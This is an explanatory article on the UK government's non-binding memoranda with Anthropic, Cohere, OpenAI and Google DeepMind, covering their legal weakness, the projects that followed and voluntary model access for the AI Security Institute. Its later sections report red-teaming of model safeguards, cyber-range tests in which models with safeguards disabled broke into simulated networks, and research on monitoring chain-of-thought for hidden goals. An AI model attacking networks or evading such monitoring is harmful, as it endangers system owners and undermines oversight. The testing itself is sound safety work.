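# UK government memoranda of understanding with frontier AI companies

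## What the memoranda are and what force they have

In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made four agreements with frontier AI companies, meaning companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models or compete to do so. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, and is less than a thousand words long. All four cover both government use of AI and research on the security of advanced models, but their emphasis otherwise varies.

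DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came first. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed it on 13 February, and DSIT published it the next day. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), with a Canadian company that builds language models mainly for businesses, was published on 16 June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), with the American developer of ChatGPT, followed on 21 July. The published versions of the Cohere and OpenAI memoranda list no signatories. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's London-based AI laboratory, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*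 (2025), which appeared on 11 December. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, also signed a memorandum with the government in June 2025, on AI and telecoms networks.

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023 to represent science and technology in Cabinet independently of another department's priorities, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was also created in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Ministers said in a written answer that its purpose is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).

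### What "not legally binding" means

A non-binding memorandum records intentions and creates no legal rights or duties. If one party does nothing, the other cannot ask a court to order performance or award damages.

The four memoranda are not contracts. English law requires that the parties to a contract intend to be legally bound, that each gives something in return for what it gets, and that the terms are certain enough for a court to apply. The memoranda fail the first test because each expressly states that the parties do not intend to be legally bound. Most of their clauses would probably also be too uncertain for a court to apply.

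The memoranda do not award any business, and none of the four contains a price. A department that wants to buy software has to follow procurement law. For a sizeable purchase, this usually means publishing the opportunity, stating the criteria and making a decision that losing bidders can challenge. The winner gets a contract with a price.

A statutory duty differs even more from the memoranda, which rest on consent alone, because Parliament can impose such a duty without the company's agreement. In DSIT's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published a month before the Anthropic memorandum, ministers said they intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one with its basis in an Act of Parliament, and to consult on legislation for the most powerful models. Twenty months later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had still not settled on a course and wrote to a Commons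 committee chair of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

The memoranda require little of either side. For example, if OpenAI never built anything in Britain, and DSIT bought Anthropic's Claude the day after publishing its memorandum with OpenAI, neither would have breached that memorandum.

Under the infrastructure section of its memorandum with DSIT, OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's infrastructure priorities. This work "may include exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, which are areas that the government designates for data centres and helps with planning and power. The section specifies no site, sum, capacity or date, so OpenAI could comply fully by attending some meetings and deciding not to proceed. If it skipped even the meetings, it would have failed to do something it said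 it "will" do, but DSIT would have no legal remedy because the memorandum is not legally binding.

DSIT is just as free to deal with other companies. Nothing in the memorandum makes OpenAI an exclusive or preferred supplier, and its last line leaves future procurement decisions unaffected. DSIT would have to follow procurement law if it bought Claude, but it owes that duty to every potential supplier, including OpenAI, with or without a memorandum. It had also signed a memorandum with Anthropic five months earlier.

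Failing to follow through could still have practical consequences. A company that announces a partnership with a government and then does nothing invites critical press coverage, which also embarrasses the minister who announced it. Officials might be slower to respond to OpenAI about the next pilot project or Growth Zone. DSIT perhaps has more to lose, since AISI's work with OpenAI's models depends on the company's cooperation, and a company that feels slighted can share less, or share it later. It is hard to judge how much these consequences matter. Reputational pressure works best when everyone can see that someone has broken a promise, and the text contains so few measurable promises that observers would struggle to identify a breach.

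### The general terms, and how to read the verbs

The Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI memoranda each set out their legal status in two sentences. Each memorandum is "voluntary", so either side can stop at any time, and there is no notice period or exit clause because none is needed. Each is also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so it does not weaken or add to any contract that the company and a department have already signed or sign later.

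The sentence on procurement is clumsier. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI each state that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", while the Cohere memorandum omits "against". Read literally, the longer wording seems to rule out only harm to a company's chances, leaving open whether a memorandum might improve them. This is probably loose drafting, but a rival supplier would worry about that possible advantage.

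Only DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind closes this gap. Under its "General terms" section, which the other memoranda lack, participation "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any current or future competition. The section also properly identifies the parties as the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, which the text labels "Google DeepMind". The named party is therefore the American company, although Hassabis signed as head of the London laboratory.

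The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature. The published text does not give a signature date, but if the parties signed close to publication, the memorandum would end around December 2028. The other three memoranda have no end date.

In a clause on conflicts of interest, the parties also state that they do not intend to do anything that could give rise to an "organisational conflict of interest" in a later procurement. A typical example is a supplier that helps a department work out what it needs and then bids to provide it. The risk is plausible here because, under the same memorandum, Google DeepMind may offer engineering expertise for projects with government departments. The clause is only a statement of intent and sets up no mechanism to manage the risk, such as a register of contacts or a rule on who may bid.

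The remaining terms exclude any financial commitment and any obligation to pursue a commercial agreement. Both parties must handle shared data in line with data protection law, including the UK GDPR, the country's main privacy statute, and they may not process personal data between them without a separate data sharing agreement. These data rules use "shall", the usual verb of legal obligation, but the obligation comes from the privacy statute and would apply equally to data that DSIT shared with Cohere or Anthropic. Similarly, DSIT states that it "intends" to procure lawfully, which it is already required to do. The Google DeepMind text is therefore clearer than the others but has no more force. Its main additions are the 36-month term and the explicit denial of a competitive advantage.

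Because the documents contain so little law, readers have to judge how firm each intention is from its verbs. "Will" is the strongest. Cohere "will provide fellows with access" to its latest models under two government fellowship programmes, and an outsider could check whether it did. "Intend to" is weaker. DSIT and Anthropic "intend to deepen our partnership", which describes a direction but no particular act. "May include" introduces examples that the parties can drop without departing from the text, as where the collaboration with OpenAI "may include cross-departmental initiatives". The verb after "will" usually matters more than "will" itself. Google DeepMind and its sister business Google Cloud "will explore" an offer of Gemini, Google's AI model, for government departments, which commits them only to looking into it.

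The table shows how the four texts cover six subjects. "Brief" means the subject gets only a phrase or one entry in a list of possibilities.

| Memorandum | Public services | Infrastructure | Science | Talent | Defence | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Brief | Brief | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Brief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Brief | Brief | Brief | Yes |
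| Google DeepMind | Yes | Brief | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All four memoranda mention public services, science and AISI, though only Google DeepMind's discusses science at any length. Only Cohere's has a section on defence, and only OpenAI's has one on infrastructure. Google DeepMind's entry under infrastructure refers to automated laboratories; its memorandum contains nothing on data centres.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

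The memoranda came out of a policy the government had adopted weeks before the first of them. Kyle had commissioned the investor Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI, and on 13 January 2025 the government published it as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with 50 recommendations. Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and that as AI grew more powerful it should become "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". The reasoning was partly about money and partly about influence. If a few companies were going to shape how advanced AI behaves, a medium-sized country would do better by being useful to them than by staying uninvolved.

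Three of the recommendations are directly relevant to the memoranda. Recommendation 23 was to keep supporting and expanding AISI. Clifford added that any regulation of frontier models should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built, which suggests that he highly valued the companies' willing cooperation.

Recommendation 33 comes closest to describing a memorandum. It called for "two-way partnerships with AI vendors and startups", in which officials would meet companies' product teams, learn what releases were coming, and influence development by telling the companies about the government's problems. Ministers agreed to it in DSIT's response, but committed the department only to "explore" such partnerships and give an update in summer 2025.

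Recommendation 50 was the most ambitious. Clifford proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with the power to make deals with the private sector and a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. He described it as a bargain. The state would offer investment, sites for computing, valuable public data, help with bringing in talent and links to the national security community, and in exchange it would secure "economic upside" and influence over how frontier AI is governed. The memoranda contain pieces of the offer but no terms of exchange: no shareholding, no guaranteed computing capacity, no formal say in a company's decisions. (Whether deals with foreign-owned companies can serve sovereign capability at all, meaning the ability to run, build or control AI without a foreigner's consent, is a separate dispute.)

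The memoranda became more explicit about their link to the AI Opportunities Action Plan as the year went on. The Anthropic memorandum does not name the plan, but it shares the phrase "shared economic prosperity, improved public services and increased personal opportunity" almost word for word with Kyle's foreword. Cohere's refers to the plan once, on attracting and training AI talent. OpenAI's refers to it twice, citing its ambition for sovereign AI and its infrastructure priorities. In December, DSIT and Google DeepMind named the plan in their opening sentence, which gave the purpose of their collaboration as "initiatives to deliver the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan". The two parties also tied the collaboration to the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between the two governments on science and technology.

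The government might then be expected to have counted the memoranda among its results when it published a progress update, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), in January 2026. In it, Kendall reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. The evidence she and her officials offered included five AI Growth Zones, up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit (the unit Clifford had proposed), and £240 million for AISI, which by then had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. The government was assessing its own work, and designating a Growth Zone does not mean that a data centre is running there, as the update acknowledges in setting out what was left to do.

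The update does not mention any of the four memoranda. It names the four companies only as former employers of people the government had recruited. Under the heading of adoption in government, where a partnership of the kind in recommendation 33 would belong, officials instead cited a new "scan function" that gives companies a single point of entry. It sits in the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. The omission of the memoranda is a little odd, given that Kendall had signed one to "deliver" the plan only weeks earlier, but it may mean only that a short document had to leave things out. Alongside the update the government launched a public dashboard, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), to show progress on each action. No action in the plan consists of signing a memorandum with a company, so a memorandum could count there only as evidence of progress on some other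 action, most naturally recommendation 33. The figure of 38 does not measure what the memoranda have achieved.

### Who answers for them now

DSIT, the ministry that made the memoranda, no longer exists. Andy Burnham abolished it when he appointed his first cabinet after replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, reports that science passed to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. In the same reshuffle Burnham sacked Kyle, who had moved to the business department, and Kendall left the government, so neither minister who had signed a memorandum remained in office.

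Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, went to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation went to what is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported that a minister told the Lords the Sovereign AI Unit and the national research funder would go there too. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned in the same debate that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, "an eternity in AI".

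The Cabinet Office did not mention the memoranda when it set out these changes. The omission matters little legally, since there were no obligations to transfer, and the Google DeepMind text names a Secretary of State acting for the Crown, which continues to exist when a ministry is abolished. In practice, though, the changes make it hard to tell which department is responsible for each part of a memorandum. For example, the Cohere memorandum's clause on AISI now falls to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which the memorandum names as a possible partner, belongs to the culture department, and so does the Incubator for AI, according to a founder of the digital service whom Ball cites. The fellowships probably belong to the business department, which took over the research funder.

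On 8 September, with the transfers still unfinished, three cabinet ministers wrote jointly to MPs about them. Their letter appears in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Some of DSIT's former functions had not yet been assigned to a department, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The ministers expected to finish by the end of that month. They said the Cabinet Office was in charge of overall AI strategy, while the business department kept AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. Different departments are therefore now responsible for the infrastructure clauses and the AISI clauses of the OpenAI memorandum. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, read the letter as an admission that parts of the old department had not been reassigned.

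Narayan has the best claim to be the minister responsible for the memoranda as a whole. He was the junior minister for AI under Starmer, Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet, and he signs his letters as Minister for Artificial Intelligence at the Cabinet Office. In December 2026 he and that department were still announcing AI partnerships, including one between British developers and Indian technology firms, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026). But Ball doubted how much of the divided AI brief Narayan would oversee from day to day, and an exchange in September 2026 partly supports this doubt. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to ministers about AI safety and about Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan and was taking a senior role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. The science minister,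 McDonald (2026), replied about Clifford and left the question of AI safety to Narayan.

MPs have had trouble reaching AISI as well. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to press for a meeting it had first requested in July.

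## Public services and infrastructure: the intentions and the results

The memoranda contain few measurable promises, so the practical way to judge them is to compare each clause with what the company and the government did next. It is harder to tell whether a memorandum influenced those actions, because a department can buy software and a company can build a laboratory without one.

### Anthropic and the two GOV.UK assistants

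DSIT and Anthropic agreed in February 2025 to explore how AI could improve the way people "access government information and services online". Two projects fit that description. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government guidance and is available to anyone with the GOV.UK app. The other project, an assistant for jobseekers that Anthropic is helping to build, does not appear to have launched.

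The Government Digital Service (GDS) announced in November 2024 that it was starting a pilot of GOV.UK Chat, three months before Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of that pilot and a later one. In the first, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions inside the app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The system's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts by users to trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers.

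The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence. GDS reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but its methodology notes mention only 45 survey responses in the app study. If the percentages come from those responses, they represent 33 and 29 people.

GDS now runs the tool on Anthropic's Claude, which it reaches through Bedrock, an Amazon service that provides access to AI models. When a reader asked why the government had not hosted its own open model, Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that his team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and had chosen for accuracy at a tolerable speed. He added that the team regularly reviews the choice. GDS built the system so that it could move to newer models. This sounds like an ordinary technical decision that GDS might well have made without Anthropic's memorandum.

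GDS opened the tool to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had by then asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS said the tool was performing as well as it had in the recent pilot, which would mean that roughly one answer in ten still fell short of GDS's standard. The tool links to the original guidance so that people can check its answers, and GDS designed it not to give advice.

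The jobseekers' assistant was announced on 27 January 2026, more than eleven months after the memorandum (AI News, 2026). Anthropic said that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an "agentic" system, meaning one that guides people through a process as well as answering their questions. The assistant would offer career advice, help people find training, explain what support they could get and direct them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations so that returning users would not have to start again, and users could control what it remembered or opt out.

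The assistant is a much riskier product than GOV.UK Chat. Someone who gets an incomplete answer about childcare guidance can check a web page, but a person who has just lost a job might miss out on a course or a payment because of poor advice. Assessors also cannot simply compare the assistant's advice with published text, because it adapts that advice to each person. A slow pilot is therefore not very surprising. In March 2026 GDS still described its agentic work as experimental, and neither Anthropic nor the government seems to have announced a launch since. Burnham's reorganisation has also separated GDS, whose staff were to build the assistant, from the Cabinet Office officials now responsible for AI adoption.

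Anthropic called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. Its engineers were to work beside civil servants at GDS so that the government could eventually maintain the system alone. Anthropic did not give a price or explain how DSIT had chosen it. This is still the clearest case of a memorandum leading to a specific project, because the subject and partners match the original clause and companies do not usually lend engineers to customers that only buy licences.

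The rest of the Anthropic memorandum lists areas to explore, including scientific research, the security of the AI supply chain, and support for start-ups and universities. DSIT also hoped to draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses Claude usage data to study how AI is spreading through the economy.

### Cohere and Google DeepMind

Cohere's memorandum focuses most on the civil service's own work. Under it, the company and DSIT would explore tools to streamline administration and improve data analysis "in domains such as health", possibly piloting them with GDS and the Incubator for AI. GDS has since used Claude for its main public assistant, though this is little evidence of which models officials use internally.

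Cohere made a firmer commitment in the talent clause, promising its latest models and expert support to fellows on two government programmes. AI Pioneer would teach researchers in other fields enough about AI to apply it to a problem in their own, and AI Global would bring AI researchers from overseas to work in Britain. Honouring the clause costs the company little, and researchers who learn on its models may go on using them.

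In defence, Cohere and the government would "exchange good practice" and look for opportunities to adopt AI safely. The examples are training and "informing the development of policy positions". The second is unusual in a document about adoption, because a company that may want to sell to the armed forces would help shape the policy under which they buy. Cohere might well have knowledge that officials need, but such advice leaves little public trace, and neither side committed to publishing it.

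Google DeepMind offered more than the other three, much of it to scientists. Under its memorandum, British researchers "will receive priority access" to four of its systems. AI co-scientist proposes and refines research hypotheses; AlphaEvolve writes algorithms and improves them through repeated testing; AlphaGenome predicts the effects of changes in DNA; and WeatherNext forecasts the weather. "Will receive" is as strong as any commitment in the four documents, but "priority" is vague. It could mean earlier access than researchers elsewhere get, more computing time, or a shorter queue. Its value depends on how tightly Google restricts each tool, and it is worth nothing for a tool that anyone can download. The company also agreed to keep working with the government on which scientific datasets to prepare for AI, with fusion energy as the example.

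The education clause is more tentative. Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini grounded in England's national curriculum, which would have to meet the government's safety expectations for schools. Education is devolved, so the tool would need further work to suit Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Google DeepMind would also support research on how AI affects teaching and learning, which ought to come before any wide use of such a tool. The commitment on "Gemini for Government" is weaker still, because the company and Google Cloud promised only to explore the offer.

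The automated laboratory has progressed furthest, at least on paper. Machines in these laboratories carry out experiments with little human handling, and software can use each result to choose the next experiment. DSIT and Google DeepMind agreed to "support the launch" of such facilities and to deal with practical obstacles, but the company did not commit to building any. Narayan told Parliament in *Government Departments*, a written answer of 18 March 2026, that Google DeepMind was opening its first automated research laboratory in the UK that year. He gave this as an example of how companies with memoranda were expanding in Britain. But Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, so it had good reasons to open a laboratory in the UK even without a memorandum.

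### OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice

OpenAI's adoption clause is the broadest. The company and DSIT would look for uses of advanced models across government and business. This work "may include" joint projects between departments on justice, defence and security, and education technology. Skills workshops and public engagement were also possible. OpenAI (2025) announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the memorandum with Kyle.

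The visible development was in justice. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025), published that October, announced an agreement to give 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI said an earlier pilot had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but did not say how much.

The Ministry of Justice's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal* promised that thousands of staff would use AI to cut 240,000 days of administrative work. That would be 96 working days for each of the 2,500 people with ChatGPT licences. The figure presumably includes other tools and other staff, or covers several years, so reading it as the expected result of the OpenAI agreement would be a mistake.

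The price is uncertain too. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, lists the ministry's purchase of "Foundational AI Tool" licences for £6,753,400 over two years from 1 October 2025. The supplier is CDW, a technology reseller, and the award description does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press cites a City AM report connecting a £6.75 million contract with the ChatGPT deal, and the dates fit. If the contract covered only 2,500 licences, each would cost about £1,350 a year, which seems high enough to suggest that it covers other things too.

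The ministry bought through a framework agreement, under which the public sector vets suppliers in advance and departments then buy from them, either directly or after a short competition. It awarded the contract on 25 September, nine weeks after OpenAI and DSIT published their memorandum in July. That is little time to plan a pilot, run it, judge the results and complete a purchase, so if City AM was right, the pilot was probably under way, or at least planned, before July.

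### The finding that DSIT had run no trials

News reports in March 2026 said that DSIT had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" (UKTN, *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*). DSIT was responding to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy that calls itself "AI-native". *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Valliance wanted to know which problems ministers meant to tackle first, whether any projects had got past the experimental stage, and how soon people could expect to benefit.

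Valliance has an interest in this subject because it advises organisations on adopting AI. Its co-founder, Tarek Nseir, used the disclosure to argue that slow delivery by government makes businesses hesitate. One department's answer about one memorandum is not evidence of how businesses behave, though he may be right. Valliance's interest does not weaken the answer itself, which came from DSIT, and DSIT had no reason to understate its progress.

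The answer is narrower than it sounds, because Valliance wrote to DSIT, and under freedom of information law each public authority answers for the information it holds. A ChatGPT pilot that the Ministry of Justice organised and paid for would not be a DSIT trial. AISI was then part of DSIT, but its testing is research on a model's capabilities and risks, which officials would not normally call a trial of a public service.

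The words "under the memorandum" narrow the answer further. The memorandum has no budget, list of projects or governing board, so it is hard to say what would count as a trial under it. An official could truthfully give the same answer even if ChatGPT were widely used across government. Seven months is also a short time compared with the other memoranda, as Anthropic and DSIT took more than eleven months just to announce a pilot.

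The finding is still informative because DSIT made the agreement, whose first stated purpose was to find places in government where advanced models could be useful. After seven months, DSIT could not name any trial it had begun as a result. If it had regarded the Ministry of Justice's purchase as a result of the memorandum, this was the obvious opportunity to say so. The disclosure suggests that any government adoption of OpenAI's products did not depend much on DSIT's partnership, though it does not show that adoption had stopped.

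OpenAI's own examples support that reading. Besides the Ministry of Justice, OpenAI cited Humphrey, an AI assistant for civil servants, and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations in minutes, a task that would take officials weeks. Both used OpenAI's technology before the memorandum. *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US and China* (Jackson, 2025) notes that Humphrey launched in January 2025 on the company's GPT-4o model, and when DSIT announced the memorandum in July, it said that Consult ran on GPT-4o. These tools are good evidence that officials found OpenAI's models useful, but they cannot be results of the later memorandum, and they show that departments did not need such an agreement to use the models.

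The memorandum may have helped in ways that leave no record. A minister's public endorsement might make a cautious department more willing to buy, and a company might learn through regular contact which official to approach. OpenAI presented the justice deal as "building on this momentum". The Ministry of Justice credited its own partnership with OpenAI for the company's new offer of data storage in Britain. Each had an obvious reason to describe events as it did. Settling the question would require the ministry's business case for the purchase or a comparable company that had sold to government without a memorandum, and preferably both.

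### Stargate UK

The infrastructure clause raises the same problem, but with more money involved. It mentioned AI Growth Zones, as well as new research facilities that OpenAI and DSIT might explore. In September 2025, two months after the memorandum, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a separate commercial project with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. The plan was for 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and up to 31,000 later.

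Stargate UK was meant to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, particularly for customers, perhaps a bank or a police force, who need their work to stay under UK jurisdiction. In its October post, OpenAI mentioned the project directly after recalling that the memorandum had "included a focus on expanding the UK's sovereign AI capability", so the company plainly wanted readers to connect the two. But the memorandum does not mention Stargate, Nvidia, Nscale or any quantity of chips; those figures appear only in the September announcement.

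On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. The pause did not breach the memorandum, but OpenAI's reasons were awkward for ministers, whose wider policy relied on AI Growth Zones to attract data centres.

The pause did not affect a smaller part of the offer, data storage in the UK, which OpenAI introduced separately from Stargate UK. British business customers have had this option since 24 October 2025, and the Ministry of Justice was the first to benefit. The option covers only storage, so a department can keep its files in a British data centre while computers elsewhere process them. Stargate UK was supposed to supply computers in Britain for that processing.

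## Voluntary access to models for the AI Security Institute

All four memoranda also cover work with AISI, for which the government needs access that only the companies can give. A department that wants a chatbot can choose among suppliers, but only Anthropic can let AISI examine an unreleased Claude model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand such a model. It relies on voluntary access, in which a company chooses to let AISI examine its models or to share information about them.

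The most valuable form of access is pre-release testing. A company gives AISI a model before releasing it, and AISI looks for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. AISI reports its findings while the company can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. A test after release may be just as rigorous, but people are already using the model by then.

A company can keep sharing information and doing joint research with AISI while withholding its newest model. Its staff might tell AISI how quickly their systems are improving or what kinds of misuse they have seen, neither of which requires giving AISI access to a model. Joint research often uses a model that is already on sale, and the two teams usually publish the results.

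### The four clauses

Cohere's AISI clause is the weakest. In their memorandum, DSIT and Cohere say they will work together on the science and standards of AI security, which "may include exploring research collaborations" with AISI. Possible subjects are societal resilience, the capabilities and risks of models, and technical safeguards.

OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, but the clause lists specific activities only as things this "may include". The main one is expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI through a "new technical information sharing programme". The clause also lists safety research and work on safeguards.

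Anthropic's clause is shorter and firmer. Under its memorandum with DSIT, the parties "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's partnership with AISI. An outsider could check whether the collaboration had continued, though one modest project might be enough to satisfy the clause. The clause does not mention testing, access to models or release dates.

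Only Google DeepMind made a commitment about access to models. It agreed with DSIT to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" as part of joint research on safety, security and societal resilience. It also promised to exchange more information, including on economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. The access commitment is loosely worded. It does not specify whom AISI would have priority over, and "technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a version of the model with the safeguards removed. It also does not mention release, so Google DeepMind could arguably satisfy it with a model that was already on sale.

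The strength of a clause is a poor guide to how much access AISI gets in practice. AISI has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company promised access in its memorandum. It was also testing models well before the memoranda existed. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, two years before its own memorandum. The words "continue" in Anthropic's clause and "existing partnership" in OpenAI's suggest that these companies also worked with AISI before signing.

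ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, also worked with AISI before signing a broader memorandum with ministers. Its research partnership with AISI began in February 2026, and it signed the memorandum in June. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) describes the new agreement as building on that partnership.

The clauses therefore seem to have added little to pre-release testing. They may have helped AISI's staff indirectly, since an official negotiating with a hesitant company could point to a document its chief executive had signed. The clearest addition is Google DeepMind's research programme, but its details are in a separate memorandum with AISI, announced on the same day as DSIT's.

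### What the cooperation has produced

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, try to break their models' safeguards against misuse. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes this work as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and says the developers gave the testers deep access. The aim was to inform governments about the risks and to help the companies fix weaknesses. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities across its pre-release tests of all companies' models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

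AISI's update on this work came in September 2025, less than two months after the OpenAI memorandum, which listed safeguards among the possible subjects. The memorandum may have encouraged the project, but the American centre took part without being a party to any of the British memoranda, so the companies evidently had other reasons to cooperate.

The tests of hacking ability have produced clearer results. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude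 Opus 4.6.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The result is a large advance on what AISI had seen in April, but it is a limited guide to real attacks because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

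For this test, AISI used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. An ordinary customer who asked a model to attack a network might only find out how often it refuses. Testers need the developer's help to learn what the model can do if someone steals it or gets around its safeguards.

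Google DeepMind's research programme is newer. Under the separate memorandum, the company shares its models, data and ideas with AISI, and the two teams publish together. One subject is whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, for signs that it is pursuing something its users do not want. Another is AI's effect on the economy. The teams plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity to help predict changes in the labour market.

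Isaac and Larter list a third subject, models that follow instructions correctly but harm a user's wellbeing. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only the first two, which it calls initial areas. Before they signed an agreement in December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked together on chain-of-thought monitoring, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

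The largest joint project by value is a £100 million laboratory, announced by the government in October 2026, that will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, and Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London life sciences company, will also support the laboratory, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026). The laboratory is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, which also includes £65 million for biological surveillance and for countermeasures such as treatments.

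On paper, the credits are worth up to twice the laboratory's own budget, but that figure is a maximum with no guaranteed minimum, and credits at list price normally cost a company less than their face value. Researchers will use the models as tools for studying biology, whereas AISI studies the models themselves, so the credits do not give AISI earlier access to new systems. None of the three companies' memoranda mentions biosecurity. Good relations with ministers and the prospect of scientists getting used to the companies' products may have helped persuade them to take part.

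### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, although American testing bodies did get it. The model was for cybersecurity and life sciences work and had looser safeguards than usual, so Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports, crediting the Financial Times, that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of testing before a release.

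Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and added that the company was working with the US government to extend access, including to international partners. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Both statements could be true, because AISI could still collaborate with Anthropic on research without access to Mythos 5.1.

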